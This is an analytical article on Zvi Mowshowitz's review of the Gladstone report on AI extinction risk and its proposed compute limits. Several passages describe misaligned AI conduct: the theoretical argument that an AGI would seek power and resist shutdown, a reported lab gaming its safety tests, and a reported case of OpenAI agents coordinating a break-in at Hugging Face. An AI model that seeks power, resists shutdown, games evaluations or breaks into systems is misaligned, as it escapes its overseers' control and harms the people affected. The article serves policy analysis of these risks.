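# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On the Gladstone Report" and the dispute over calling AI an extinction-level threat

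## The Gladstone report and Mowshowitz's review of it

The Gladstone report, formally titled *Defense in Depth*, is a plan for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy, wrote it under contract to the US State Department and published it on 11 March 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophes on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, with human extinction as the worst case. They wanted the US government to license developers, set legal limits on the computing power used to train a model, and eventually seek a treaty.

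Later that month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published "On the Gladstone Report", a long section-by-section review. He shared most of the authors' alarm and liked the outline of their plan. But he thought their evidence would not persuade anyone who already knew the arguments and doubted them, and that their proposed limits were much too strict.

### How the report came about

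Jeremie and Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and chief technology officer, are brothers who had earlier run an AI start-up. They told VentureBeat that their worries began in 2019 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and became serious a year later with GPT-3. The jump between the two models convinced them that making such systems bigger would keep making them more capable. They left their company, spent about a year doing research and briefing defence officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, and founded Gladstone in 2022 with Mark Beall. *Avoiding extinction*, GZERO's interview with Jeremie Harris, puts the founding in 2021. Beall had been chief of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat*, a Daily Mail story about the report.

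The Harris brothers began briefing US officials in 2021. They recalled in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the article that broke the story of the report, that officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found an office willing to take responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won, and public records show a $250,000 federal contract dating from that November. The department did not answer TIME's question about what it decided.

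The department commissioned the report a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to a passage from Gladstone quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. The bureau was therefore not reacting to ChatGPT's release when it ordered the work.

The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from three governments, security experts, and people from cloud computing companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team sought out every important body of informed opinion, including sceptics, and held workshops where government weapons experts attacked the draft recommendations. The team chose the people itself, starting with contributors to the field it already knew of, many of them personally. This is a sensible way to collect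 expert opinion, but not a way to measure how common an opinion is.

Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024. TIME gives its length as 247 pages, while Mowshowitz counts 284, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references. Neither explains the difference. Mowshowitz had to ask Gladstone for the full text. Anyone who did not ask had only a 13-page executive summary and the press coverage.

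### The vocabulary and the five lines of effort

The Gladstone report defines a *frontier lab* as an organization that builds cutting-edge, general-purpose AI and whose research aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It defines *AGI* as an AI system that can outperform humans in every economic and strategically relevant domain, including making long-term plans that would work in the real world. TIME's article uses a looser definition, under which AGI need only do most tasks as well as a person. Readers who apply TIME's definition to the report will expect AGI sooner than the report's own definition warrants.

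The Gladstone report covers two dangers. *Weaponization* is the deliberate use of AI for attacks, such as designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. *Loss of control* is a failure in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Harris and colleagues attribute this failure to poor *alignment*, meaning that the system pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended, rather than to malice. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, they write that a misaligned AGI is dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". It finds effective strategies, and for most goals those involve gaining power. They call both dangers *catastrophic risks*, which they define as risks up to and including human extinction, with no lower limit such as a number of deaths.

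The report's proposals use two more terms. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers call these operations FLOP and write the total as a power of ten, so a model at 10^25 took ten times as much computation as one at 10^24. The authors base their rules on training compute because training a leading model requires high-end chips, which they see as the main bottleneck in AI progress and the best place for a government to intervene. A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training. Publishing them, a practice known as *open weights*, lets anyone run and alter the model. Users can then strip out the safety features cheaply, Edouard Harris told TIME, and the developer can never take the model back.

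The plan has five "lines of effort", in rough chronological order. The first is a set of interim measures that the executive branch could take within one to three years: an observatory to track AI development, provisional safety rules for developers with a task force to oversee them, and tighter controls on the supply of chips and other components. The second would prepare the government for AI emergencies through working groups, training for officials, contingency plans and a list of warning signs. Under the third, the government would fund AI safety research and develop technical standards. Under the fourth, Congress would turn the provisional rules into permanent law, backed by a new licensing agency and civil and criminal liability. The fifth would extend the system abroad by treaty, with an international agency to check compliance and a joint regime among allies to control the supply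 chain.

"Defense in depth", the phrase in the report's title, means using several overlapping controls so that protection remains if any one of them fails. The authors call their recommendations "semi-flexible", concede that some may be flawed, and ask specialists to vet them.

### How the review proceeds

Mowshowitz says the Gladstone report is really two reports, one describing a threat and the other a remedy, and he judges each separately.

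Mowshowitz discusses the threat in the same order as the report, starting with the dangers and who might cause them. He then takes up its answers to four objections: that the companies can regulate themselves, that rules would make the United States lose its competitive edge, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the report leaves out the best objection, which is that governments are bad at regulating. He turns next to what the authors heard inside the labs. He believes most of their account, but he already believed it before reading the report, and he keeps asking whether anything in it would change a well-read sceptic's mind. He concludes that nothing would, and calls the report a failure as an attempt to persuade that reader.

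That is a demanding test, and the bureau that commissioned the report may not have applied it. The bureau wanted help with a decision, and many of the officials who would read the report had never followed the public argument. Mowshowitz allows for this, writing that for a reader new to the subject, the report is good work and its reasoning is better than most.

Mowshowitz takes the report's proposals out of order. He begins with the fourth line of effort, because the interim rules in the first are largely the same system introduced earlier, then turns to the treaty, and then to the first three lines. He repeatedly says that one should "talk price", meaning that the structure of the rules is right and the argument should be over how strict to make them, especially how much computing power should trigger each rule. He finds most of the proposals for training officials and funding research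 unobjectionable, if sometimes vague. He thinks the whole package asks for far more than is practical or necessary, but he would take it over doing nothing if other countries could be brought in.

Someone on Gladstone's side replied under the copy of the review on the discussion site LessWrong, calling the review a good and accurate summary apart from a correction about the status of the numbers.

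### Whose report it was

Mowshowitz also suggested that the report could be useful because some people might feel they had social permission to take the subject seriously once a "government report" had raised it. He was using the term loosely, as many others did that week. Elsewhere in the review he calls the report government-commissioned.

The report's first page describes it as "produced for review" by the State Department, makes the authors responsible for the contents, and states that their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. The department did not respond to several requests for comment from TIME. In CNN's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Matt Egan reported that a department official confirmed it had commissioned the report and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. In June 2024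 the department repeated this to The Washington Times (2024) and added that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. It also noted that people in AI disagree about how urgent the risk is.

TIME and CNN correctly described the report as "commissioned" in their headlines, but other outlets attributed it to the State Department itself. The headline of WIOD's *State Dept* (2024), a radio station's article, had the department declaring AI an extinction-level threat, and the text said the department had "compiled" the report. The Daily Mail's headline attributed the warning to a "State Department report", although the article quoted the disclaimer. TweakTown, a technology site, began with "commissioned by" but was calling it "the US State Department report" by the fourth sentence. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, William Falcon, who heads the AI company Lightning AI,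 mistakenly attributed the extinction claim to TIME and called it very silly.

Attributing the report to the State Department makes it seem more official than it is. The $250,000 contract shows that one bureau, whose job is to identify new kinds of mass-casualty weapon, thought AI was worth studying, but not that the bureau accepted the findings, let alone that the department or the White House did. The State Department did not make the extinction claim, so its name is no reason to give the claim extra weight.

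### The dispute over independence

Other critics accepted that Gladstone had written the report and criticized the firm itself. Their main charge was that Gladstone spoke for *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. The label carried a stigma in 2024 because Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of the movement's large funders.

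Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed to Edouard Harris's writing on LessWrong, where fears of AI catastrophe have long been common. VentureBeat reported that he had called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question there. In this thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips consumes everything else. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* placed the report in a pattern of effective altruist influence over US policy and found its proposals strikingly similar to the movement's. It also noted that Harris had collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe. Harris has said that he is not an effective altruist. He did not respond when the Daily Beast asked about his work with MIRI.

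Years of posts on a forum, and a collaboration whose nature the Daily Beast itself calls unclear, are thin evidence. They suggest where one author's views came from, but they don't show whether the views are correct. The article also opens by describing people who think AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, which is not what the report argues. The report defines loss of control in terms of what a system can do, not whether it is conscious.

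The critics had a stronger point about the timing of a political launch. Beall had left Gladstone before publication to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It launched on 11 March, the day the report came out, and aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The Daily Beast concluded that the report had also served to promote the committee. Beall did little to counter that impression. He praised Gladstone's work to VentureBeat and added that "now, the real work begins". Asked whether he would seek money from effective altruist organizations, he said only that he wanted as large a coalition as possible.

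Jeremie Harris answered these charges in the same article. He said that national security agencies routinely commission such studies when they lack the expertise themselves, and that the State Department had come to Gladstone for neutral technical analysis. He said the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organization with a vested interest in the outcome. He also said that Beall's committee was entirely separate and that Gladstone had no say in when it launched. Mowshowitz granted that the report's ideas line up well with those common on LessWrong, but wrote that Gladstone was "in no way funded by or linked to EA".

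Nobody produced evidence against either man on funding. "Linked" is harder to defend if it covers people as well as money, because Edouard Harris has a history with LessWrong and MIRI. Mowshowitz gives no source for the statement, and he is not neutral, since he shares the outlook in question and his review also appeared on LessWrong.

The critics gave less attention to a plainer conflict of interest, which TIME mentioned in parentheses. Gladstone's business is briefing government employees on AI, and parts of its plan recommend that the government spend heavily on educating them about AI. The firm therefore stood to gain if the department followed its advice. That does not make the advice wrong, and officials probably did need the education.

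Both the company and the campaign seem to have continued after the controversy. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a three-year contract for the use of AI in flight testing that the US Air Force awarded in June 2025 to Gladstone.Ai, apparently the same company. Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican consultant who founded the super PAC with Beall, now runs an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI. According to its encyclopedia entry, the group opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

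## The claim that AI could be an "extinction-level threat"

In its best-known sentence, which Egan quoted for CNN, the Gladstone report states that advanced AI could, at worst, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The sentence gives no probability or date. It describes extinction as possible, which may be reason enough for a government to plan for it, but does not forecast it.

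The phrase "extinction-level threat" does not appear in the executive summary. There Harris and colleagues warn of "potentially devastating consequences to global security" if a lab lost control of its AI, and compare the danger to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which can kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone. Human extinction comes up only in the footnote that defines catastrophic risk and in the title of a news article in the bibliography. Jeremie Harris was milder still with GZERO. He said he could not be certain, but that a growing body of data suggested the risks "could lead to WMD-scale effects" if nobody managed them properly.

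### How the press used the phrase

TIME put "extinction-level" in its headline and kept "in the worst case" in its opening sentence. A shorter headline for the same article dropped "could" and began "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk". CNN kept both "could" and the worst case. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, which drew on TIME and the executive summary, left out the worst case and told readers that AI "could potentially lead to human extinction". Krietzberg (2024), a reporter for TheStreet who had read the whole report, replaced the worst case with a different condition in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, writing that AI could pose such a threat "if it remains unregulated". That wording makes extinction sound like the expected result of doing nothing.

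William Falcon of Lightning AI departed furthest from the original claim. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he said TIME had predicted that open-source AI "will cause" an extinction-level event. TIME's article does not predict this. It covers a proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, and Edouard Harris's warning that an open model which looks safe "could still be dangerous down the road". Harris also called open source "massively positive for the world" overall. Falcon, whose company runs an open-source platform, changed "could" to "will" and presented one possible route to harm as the only cause. He also said closed models were more likely than open ones to cause extinction. Mowshowitz's view is close to that, since most of his worry over the next few years was about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep their best models closed.

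### The 4% to 20% estimates

Gladstone privately asked technical staff at frontier labs how likely it was that an incident involving AI would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. These were the only new probabilities Gladstone gathered, and they were not estimates of extinction risk. Gladstone warned, as Egan noted, that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

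According to Krietzberg, one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people. He called the 20% figure slightly anomalous and added that the people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. In a group that small, that subset may be two or three people. The range shows that some insiders held such views in early 2024, but not how common those views were.

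Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, seems to have objected on these grounds. He declined to comment on the report to VentureBeat but pointed to a post that he said summed up his opinion, presumably one about how unscientific the survey was. Someone commented under the post that a Twitter poll would have given more representative data. This is a good objection to the percentages, but the extinction sentence doesn't depend on them.

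The question itself was vague. Mowshowitz asks whether the result of an election has "global and irreversible" effects, and whether it would count if an AI campaign swung the White House. He gets round the problem by treating the question as one about catastrophe, and borrows a definition that he attributes to Anthropic: at least 1,000 deaths, or $200 billion in damage. By that standard he puts himself at the low end of the range for 2024. He would not, he says, offer odds of 26 to 1 against a catastrophe that year. (Anyone offering those odds loses money on average if the true chance is above about 3.7%.)

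If the same people had given 4% to 20% as the chance of *extinction* in 2024, Mowshowitz would have called the numbers "crazy high", because he expects the threat to human existence to arrive with AGI and whatever follows it, which nobody had built. A single very bad cyberattack, by contrast, might do $200 billion in damage, and people could launch it with systems not far beyond those of 2024.

Mowshowitz may agree with the lab staff less than he appears to, because they used different standards. An accident that killed 1,000 people in one city would meet the standard he borrowed, but it would hardly be global. Some of the people Gladstone asked may have been picturing something far worse than he was. The year ended without any such event, but that is only weak evidence about the estimates, since even the person who said 20% thought it probably wouldn't happen.

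### What the lab staff told Gladstone

The rest of the authors' new evidence came from conversations inside the labs, several of which Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. One employee worried about a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not adequately contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately judged that security at many labs would not stop a skilled, persistent attacker from stealing a model, and the authors thought such thefts were likely to succeed "if they have not already". A person with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance. Egan adds that one person thought releasing the weights of a forthcoming model would be "horribly bad", because the model's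 powers of persuasion could "break democracy".

The Gladstone report does not name the speakers or their employers. None of them predicted extinction in the quoted remarks. Weak security increases the danger of weaponization because it makes it easier for a hostile state or criminal group to obtain a powerful model. Poor containment matters for loss of control, but only once a lab has a system capable of escaping.

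Mowshowitz calls this material anecdotal. Gladstone talked to about 200 people, and he counts three of them in the passage on loss of control. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most worried, each describing their biggest worry. If the other 197 thought all was well, three worried people would not be so bad. Comparing three with 200 is a little unfair to Gladstone, because the 200 included government officials and outside security experts who could not have spoken about conditions in a lab. The relevant figure is the share of lab employees who were worried, which the report doesn't give.

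Perrigo also quotes Jeremie Harris describing the project as a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their employers were on a safe course. This strengthens the sceptic's case, because people who weren't worried had no reason to contact such a project. Harris explained that many of his sources feared losing their influence over decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason to withhold names, but Gladstone could still have asked everyone the same question and counted the answers.

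This is roughly what Mowshowitz asks for. He wants to know what percentage thought their lab was unprepared, and says that convincing the unconvinced would take something "more systematic, more difficult to fake or slant". He does think the labs' precautions are inadequate, and he had heard from other sources that many employees shared these fears. One lab had reportedly tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls, which he says set a terrible precedent even if the actual risk at the time was probably minimal. The claims about theft puzzle him more, since no stolen weights had turned up anywhere. He presumes that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

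### The argument for losing control

The interviews contain so little about extinction that the claim has to rest on an argument about how AGI would behave. The Gladstone Report concedes, in a passage that Krietzberg quotes, that there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would be either dangerous or safe. It relies on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and admits that this approach has "significant limitations". Jeremie Harris sounded more certain on CNN, where he cited research from leading AI conferences suggesting that systems above some level of ability could become uncontrollable.

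The argument begins with a misaligned AGI that seeks power because power is useful for most goals. It would also try to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve anything while off. People would fail to stop it because it plans better than they do.

A critic can dispute any of these steps, and even if they all hold, they don't show that AI would cause extinction. The Gladstone report's definition of loss of control doesn't specify the system's impact, which could be the death of everyone, a permanent loss of human influence, or great damage that people survive. Showing that an uncontrolled system would cause extinction requires a further argument about its goals and capabilities.

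Krietzberg complained that the report mentioned evidence for power-seeking AI without exploring it. Mowshowitz noticed much the same gap. He found links to arguments elsewhere instead of the arguments themselves, and could see why many people would be disappointed. Without direct evidence either way, readers tend to keep the opinion they already had. Edouard Harris offered TIME an analogy with Russian roulette, in which the labs pull the trigger, find that they are fine and pull it again. Surviving one model does prove little about the next, but the analogy assumes that the danger exists, which the sceptics doubt.

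Mowshowitz also thinks "the Gladstone Report" leaves out half of the danger, because it deals only with loss of control through alignment failure. He expects trouble even if alignment is solved and every system does what its owner wants. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, and the same goes for armies and governments. Each then has a reason to hand over more decisions, and to build systems that seek power on its behalf. People could give up control step by step this way, meaning well throughout. Others might hand it over for fun, or because they think AI deserves it more. Mowshowitz considers it unnatural for something smarter and more competitive to stay under the control of something less so, and thinks anyone who expects this to last should have to prove it.

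Mowshowitz thinks the Gladstone Report undersells the threat and also fails to prove it. He says he is alarmed, though less than its writers are, and believes AGI will endanger human existence when it arrives. The report sets the doubts of Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, against the worries of other researchers. He sees these as competing appeals to authority that should change nobody's mind.

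### AGI and the charge of distraction

Krietzberg objected that the whole case depended on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts thought impossible. David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more moderate. He told Krietzberg that he saw "a lot of hype" alongside real threats, that AI still made things up too often, and that AGI was a long way off. Yet he thought the report's five lines of effort offered good ways forward, especially the proposal to secure the supply chain. His view suggests that one can doubt the extinction claim and still want much of the policy. The Gladstone report also conceded that companies which promise AGI within a few years may have reasons to exaggerate.

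This objection has lost much of its force. Krietzberg called the apparent intelligence of language models a mirage. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that by September 2026 OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. That same month, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published a survey of 111 American national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Twenty of them thought AI would never far surpass people in every domain, and a few rejected "AGI" as a useful idea for policy. An early date for AGI does not make it lethal, but it removes one reason for not asking whether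 it could be.

The harshest line in Krietzberg's article came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the White House on technology in 2021: "There's no science in X risk" (existential risk). He had said this the year before, so he was not judging Gladstone's work. He made two separate claims, that arguments about future catastrophe are not credible and that they should not take priority over harms people already suffer.

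The Gladstone Report answers the second claim by saying that governments should deal with both extinction risk and AI's other problems, in proportion to the threat. Mowshowitz adds that the report's proposals would make none of those other problems worse and would help with several. He also thinks the distraction argument could be used against working on almost anything, and he points out that people have to be alive to pursue social justice.

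Mowshowitz's reply is fair to someone who accepts the danger and worries only that other issues will be neglected. It doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's first claim, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that people who see no threat are making a different argument. He is also too quick to dismiss any conflict between addressing extinction risk and addressing other harms. Legislators have limited time, and a licensing law for frontier models would do little about algorithmic bias, one of the problems on Bader's list. Krietzberg accused the Gladstone report of ignoring present harms altogether. By Mowshowitz's account, the report mentions other categories of risk and calls them important, but treats them as outside its scope.

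Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had criticized Edouard Harris's forum posts in March, returned to the subject that December in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a review of the year's "AI panic". She listed Gladstone's plan among several that would have restricted models already in use, and wrote that all of them came with predictions of doom past a certain size of model. She found the prediction ridiculous because the models were now out and nothing had happened. That counts against anyone who expected disaster from the models of 2024. But the line she quoted from Gladstone, that such models "are considered dangerous until proven safe", describes a rule about the burden of proof, and a regulator can apply such a rule to a product that turns out to be harmless.

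### Surveys, warnings and incidents since 2024

The 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues comes closer to the systematic data Mowshowitz wanted. It also distinguished levels of harm, which Gladstone did not, by asking separately about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 and about extinction within 50 years. About 26% of respondents gave the catastrophe a chance of at least 10%, while a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%. Ten million deaths would be an immense disaster, but they would amount to roughly one person in 800.

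They also asked how likely it was that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Many of these practitioners evidently think that people could lose control of AI and still survive, so their estimates of losing control can't be used as estimates of the risk of extinction. Their ranking of threats is also relevant to Mowshowitz's complaint about competition. Misuse by adversaries ranked first, and 72% put it in their top three, but 39% chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI.

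The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and personal referrals, so the 111 who answered probably care about AI more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. If those facts biased the answers, it was probably towards alarm, which makes the low figure for extinction more striking. But 87% of the respondents had served in the US government, and experience in diplomacy or defence doesn't give anyone special insight into how a superhuman machine would behave.

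The Institute for Security and Technology itself misstated its survey results. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), said that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, when 33% was the median probability. According to Mauro's write-up of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen.

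AI researchers have given higher figures for extinction. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. A narrower question should get a lower answer, so the wording probably affected the results. "Similarly severe" also includes outcomes that people survive.

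Lab employees have begun to say publicly what Gladstone's sources would say only anonymously. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees are more concerned.

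These statements are better evidence than Gladstone's quotations because the speakers gave their names, two of them hold senior posts, and Hubinger was talking about extinction itself. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, critics see such warnings as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. But marketing doesn't easily explain why an engineer would quit and call his employer irresponsible. Still, the people who speak up are self-selected, as they were in 2024, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment. Marks gave no figures for his claim about seniority. Nobody has published the count Mowshowitz asked for, which would show how many people in each lab think their lab is unprepared.

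METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR is an outside evaluator, and three investigators worked on site at OpenAI for the report. In 2024, Gladstone had to argue mostly from theory that AI systems might act against the limits people set for them, but in this case some did. However, the agents targeted one company's computers, and the break-in is not evidence that a more capable system would try to kill everyone or be able to do so.

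## The proposed limits on computing power

The Gladstone plan would stop companies from building the most dangerous systems by limiting how much compute they may use in training. It sorts AI models into four tiers. Developers of Tier 1 models, the great majority, would carry on as before. Tier 2 developers would have some duties, including testing what the model knows. Tier 3 developers would have to protect the model's weights, because the authors think a leak at that level could do irreversible harm to national security. Training a Tier 4 model would be illegal for now, because the authors consider the danger of losing control of it too high.

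### From a breakout time to a limit

Harris and colleagues base the limits on the *AI breakout timeline*, which is how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that equals the current state of the art. Government planners decide how much warning they need before a hostile group could have such a system, and regulators set the limits accordingly. In the report's example, the target is a breakout time of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions.

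A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Mowshowitz cites an estimate, based on work by the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4×10^17 operations a second, which some 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could manage at 40% of their rated speed. Anyone with more chips would break out sooner. One reader of the review said Meta had 350,000 H100s, enough in principle to train GPT-4 in two days. Worst-case assumptions tighten the limit further, because an actor with methods ten times as efficient would need only about 110 chips.

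So a limit on the size of training runs can't create an 18-month gap by itself. The government would also have to control who gets chips, and developers would have to keep their weights secret, since a rival who obtains the weights doesn't have to start from scratch. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, a companion study for the State Department, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) found that open models in some cases trailed the best proprietary ones by less than a year, which was already short of the 18-month target.

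### The numbers, and where GPT-4 falls

The table gives the example floors as Mowshowitz reads them, beside the ones he would choose.

| Tier | Main consequence | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some duties, including a knowledge test | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | Developer must protect the weights | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 FLOP |
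| 4 | Training prohibited | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 FLOP |

GPT-4 was trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold for Gladstone's prohibited tier. Mowshowitz also places Google's Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2 (just barely) and presumably Claude 3 in that tier. Under his own thresholds, OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 as an ordinary Tier 2 model, or as a Tier 3 model if that tier started at 10^25.

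TIME describes the example differently, with the ban starting "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. That would cap training compute at about the level already reached, whereas a ban at 10^25 would outlaw products already on sale. On the estimate of GPT-4's compute that Mowshowitz uses, TIME's description therefore understates the ban. The two accounts might still be compatible, because OpenAI has never published the true figure. If it were less than half the estimate, 10^25 would be just above it.

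A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, though only developers of Tier 2 models would have to test for this. This was a sensible way to try to catch models that are more capable than their compute suggests, but it soon became outdated. In April 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3-small, which scored 75% after roughly 2×10^23 FLOP of training. That score would have put it in the same tier as GPT-3.5, which took more than ten times the compute. The smaller Phi-3-mini scored 69% with too little compute to require testing.

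### Examples or recommendations?

Edouard Harris responded to the review by saying that all these numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they were meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the report's principles. The field was moving so fast that any figure might be out of date before officials had absorbed the report. He added that the same correction applied to most of the commentary by Ben Brooks, another critic who had read the full text.

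Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted missing the point. But he thought the warning had to appear everywhere a reader might see the numbers on their own, and that people would treat them as a proposal even with the warning. He thought this was partly fair, because an example should be what its author would pick if forced to choose.

Harris describes the Gladstone Report accurately. Its executive summary presents the 18-month regime as an example, and regulators are expected to set their own thresholds. But the example's low thresholds follow from the method. A long breakout time and worst-case assumptions will always lead to strict limits, so a critic who finds the limits too strict is partly disagreeing with the method.

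### Why Mowshowitz wanted higher limits

Mowshowitz based much of his case on what models could do at the time. He wrote that a leak of GPT-3.5 "wouldn't be awesome" but would hardly matter within a year, because better models would be available anyway. He saw no practical way to stop GPT-4-level models from becoming generally available before long. He therefore wanted the duty to protect weights to apply only to models substantially stronger than GPT-4.

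Mowshowitz also thought a ban at 10^25 would force the government either to make companies withdraw existing models or to grant those models a permanent monopoly, and he wanted neither. He would not have given GPT-4 "four 9s of safety" (a 99.99% chance of no disaster) with its weights open for years, but he thought society would have to give up too much to be that careful. He thought there was at least a case that the world was not ready for the next generation of models, such as GPT-5.

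Mowshowitz also expected the low example numbers, taken literally, to drive AI development overseas, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China, and to make a treaty harder to get. He expected his own numbers to have little effect on competitiveness, except for future models that might be dangerous.

His remaining argument is bleaker. If superintelligence were coming very soon on roughly 2024 levels of compute, and it went catastrophically wrong by default, he did not believe anyone could make the sacrifices needed to save that world. The argument is about where a limit could help and does not show that such a world is unlikely. Someone who thinks it likely could reasonably want the stricter limits, even if they required great sacrifices.

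### The prospects for a ban or a pause

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. American policy at the time asked for more transparency from developers above a certain level of compute, and he expected that to continue unless an outside shock changed it. Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, before a shock came along, and that he himself expected more shocks.

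Industry had obvious reasons to resist the limits. TIME reported that Harris and his co-authors hoped a ban would calm the race between developers and slow the chip industry's work on faster hardware. One reader of the review pointed out that Nvidia stood to earn well over $100 billion a year from its next chips, and so had the motive and the money to lobby against any limit. The authors also saw a danger that overregulation might strengthen foreign chipmakers and cause the United States to lose its influence over the supply chain.

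If no law was available, the plan was to call on the labs to restrain themselves. Mowshowitz replied, "Good luck with that." He wrote that the major companies would not agree to a voluntary pause at 10^26 without much stronger evidence that they needed one, and that cloud providers would not cooperate either. That figure is ten times the limit in the example ban, presumably because the labs had already passed 10^25. Companies passed 10^26 in 2025, and no general pause took place.

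Allen's prediction about the ban has also held up, although policy has not stayed where he expected. The transparency threshold he described came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The software company MindStudio reports on its blog that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said the absence of numerical thresholds is deliberate.

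The government has nevertheless intervened more forcefully than Allen foresaw. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". These measures control who may use a finished model but don't limit the size of the models companies may train. With a published threshold, despite its faults, companies would at least know in advance whether the restrictions applied to them.

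### Better algorithms

The main technical objection to any fixed limit is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. According to a 2023 survey by Harris and colleagues, compute for the leading models was growing fourfold a year, but researchers were also finding better training methods. Once someone discovers one, others can use it at no extra cost.

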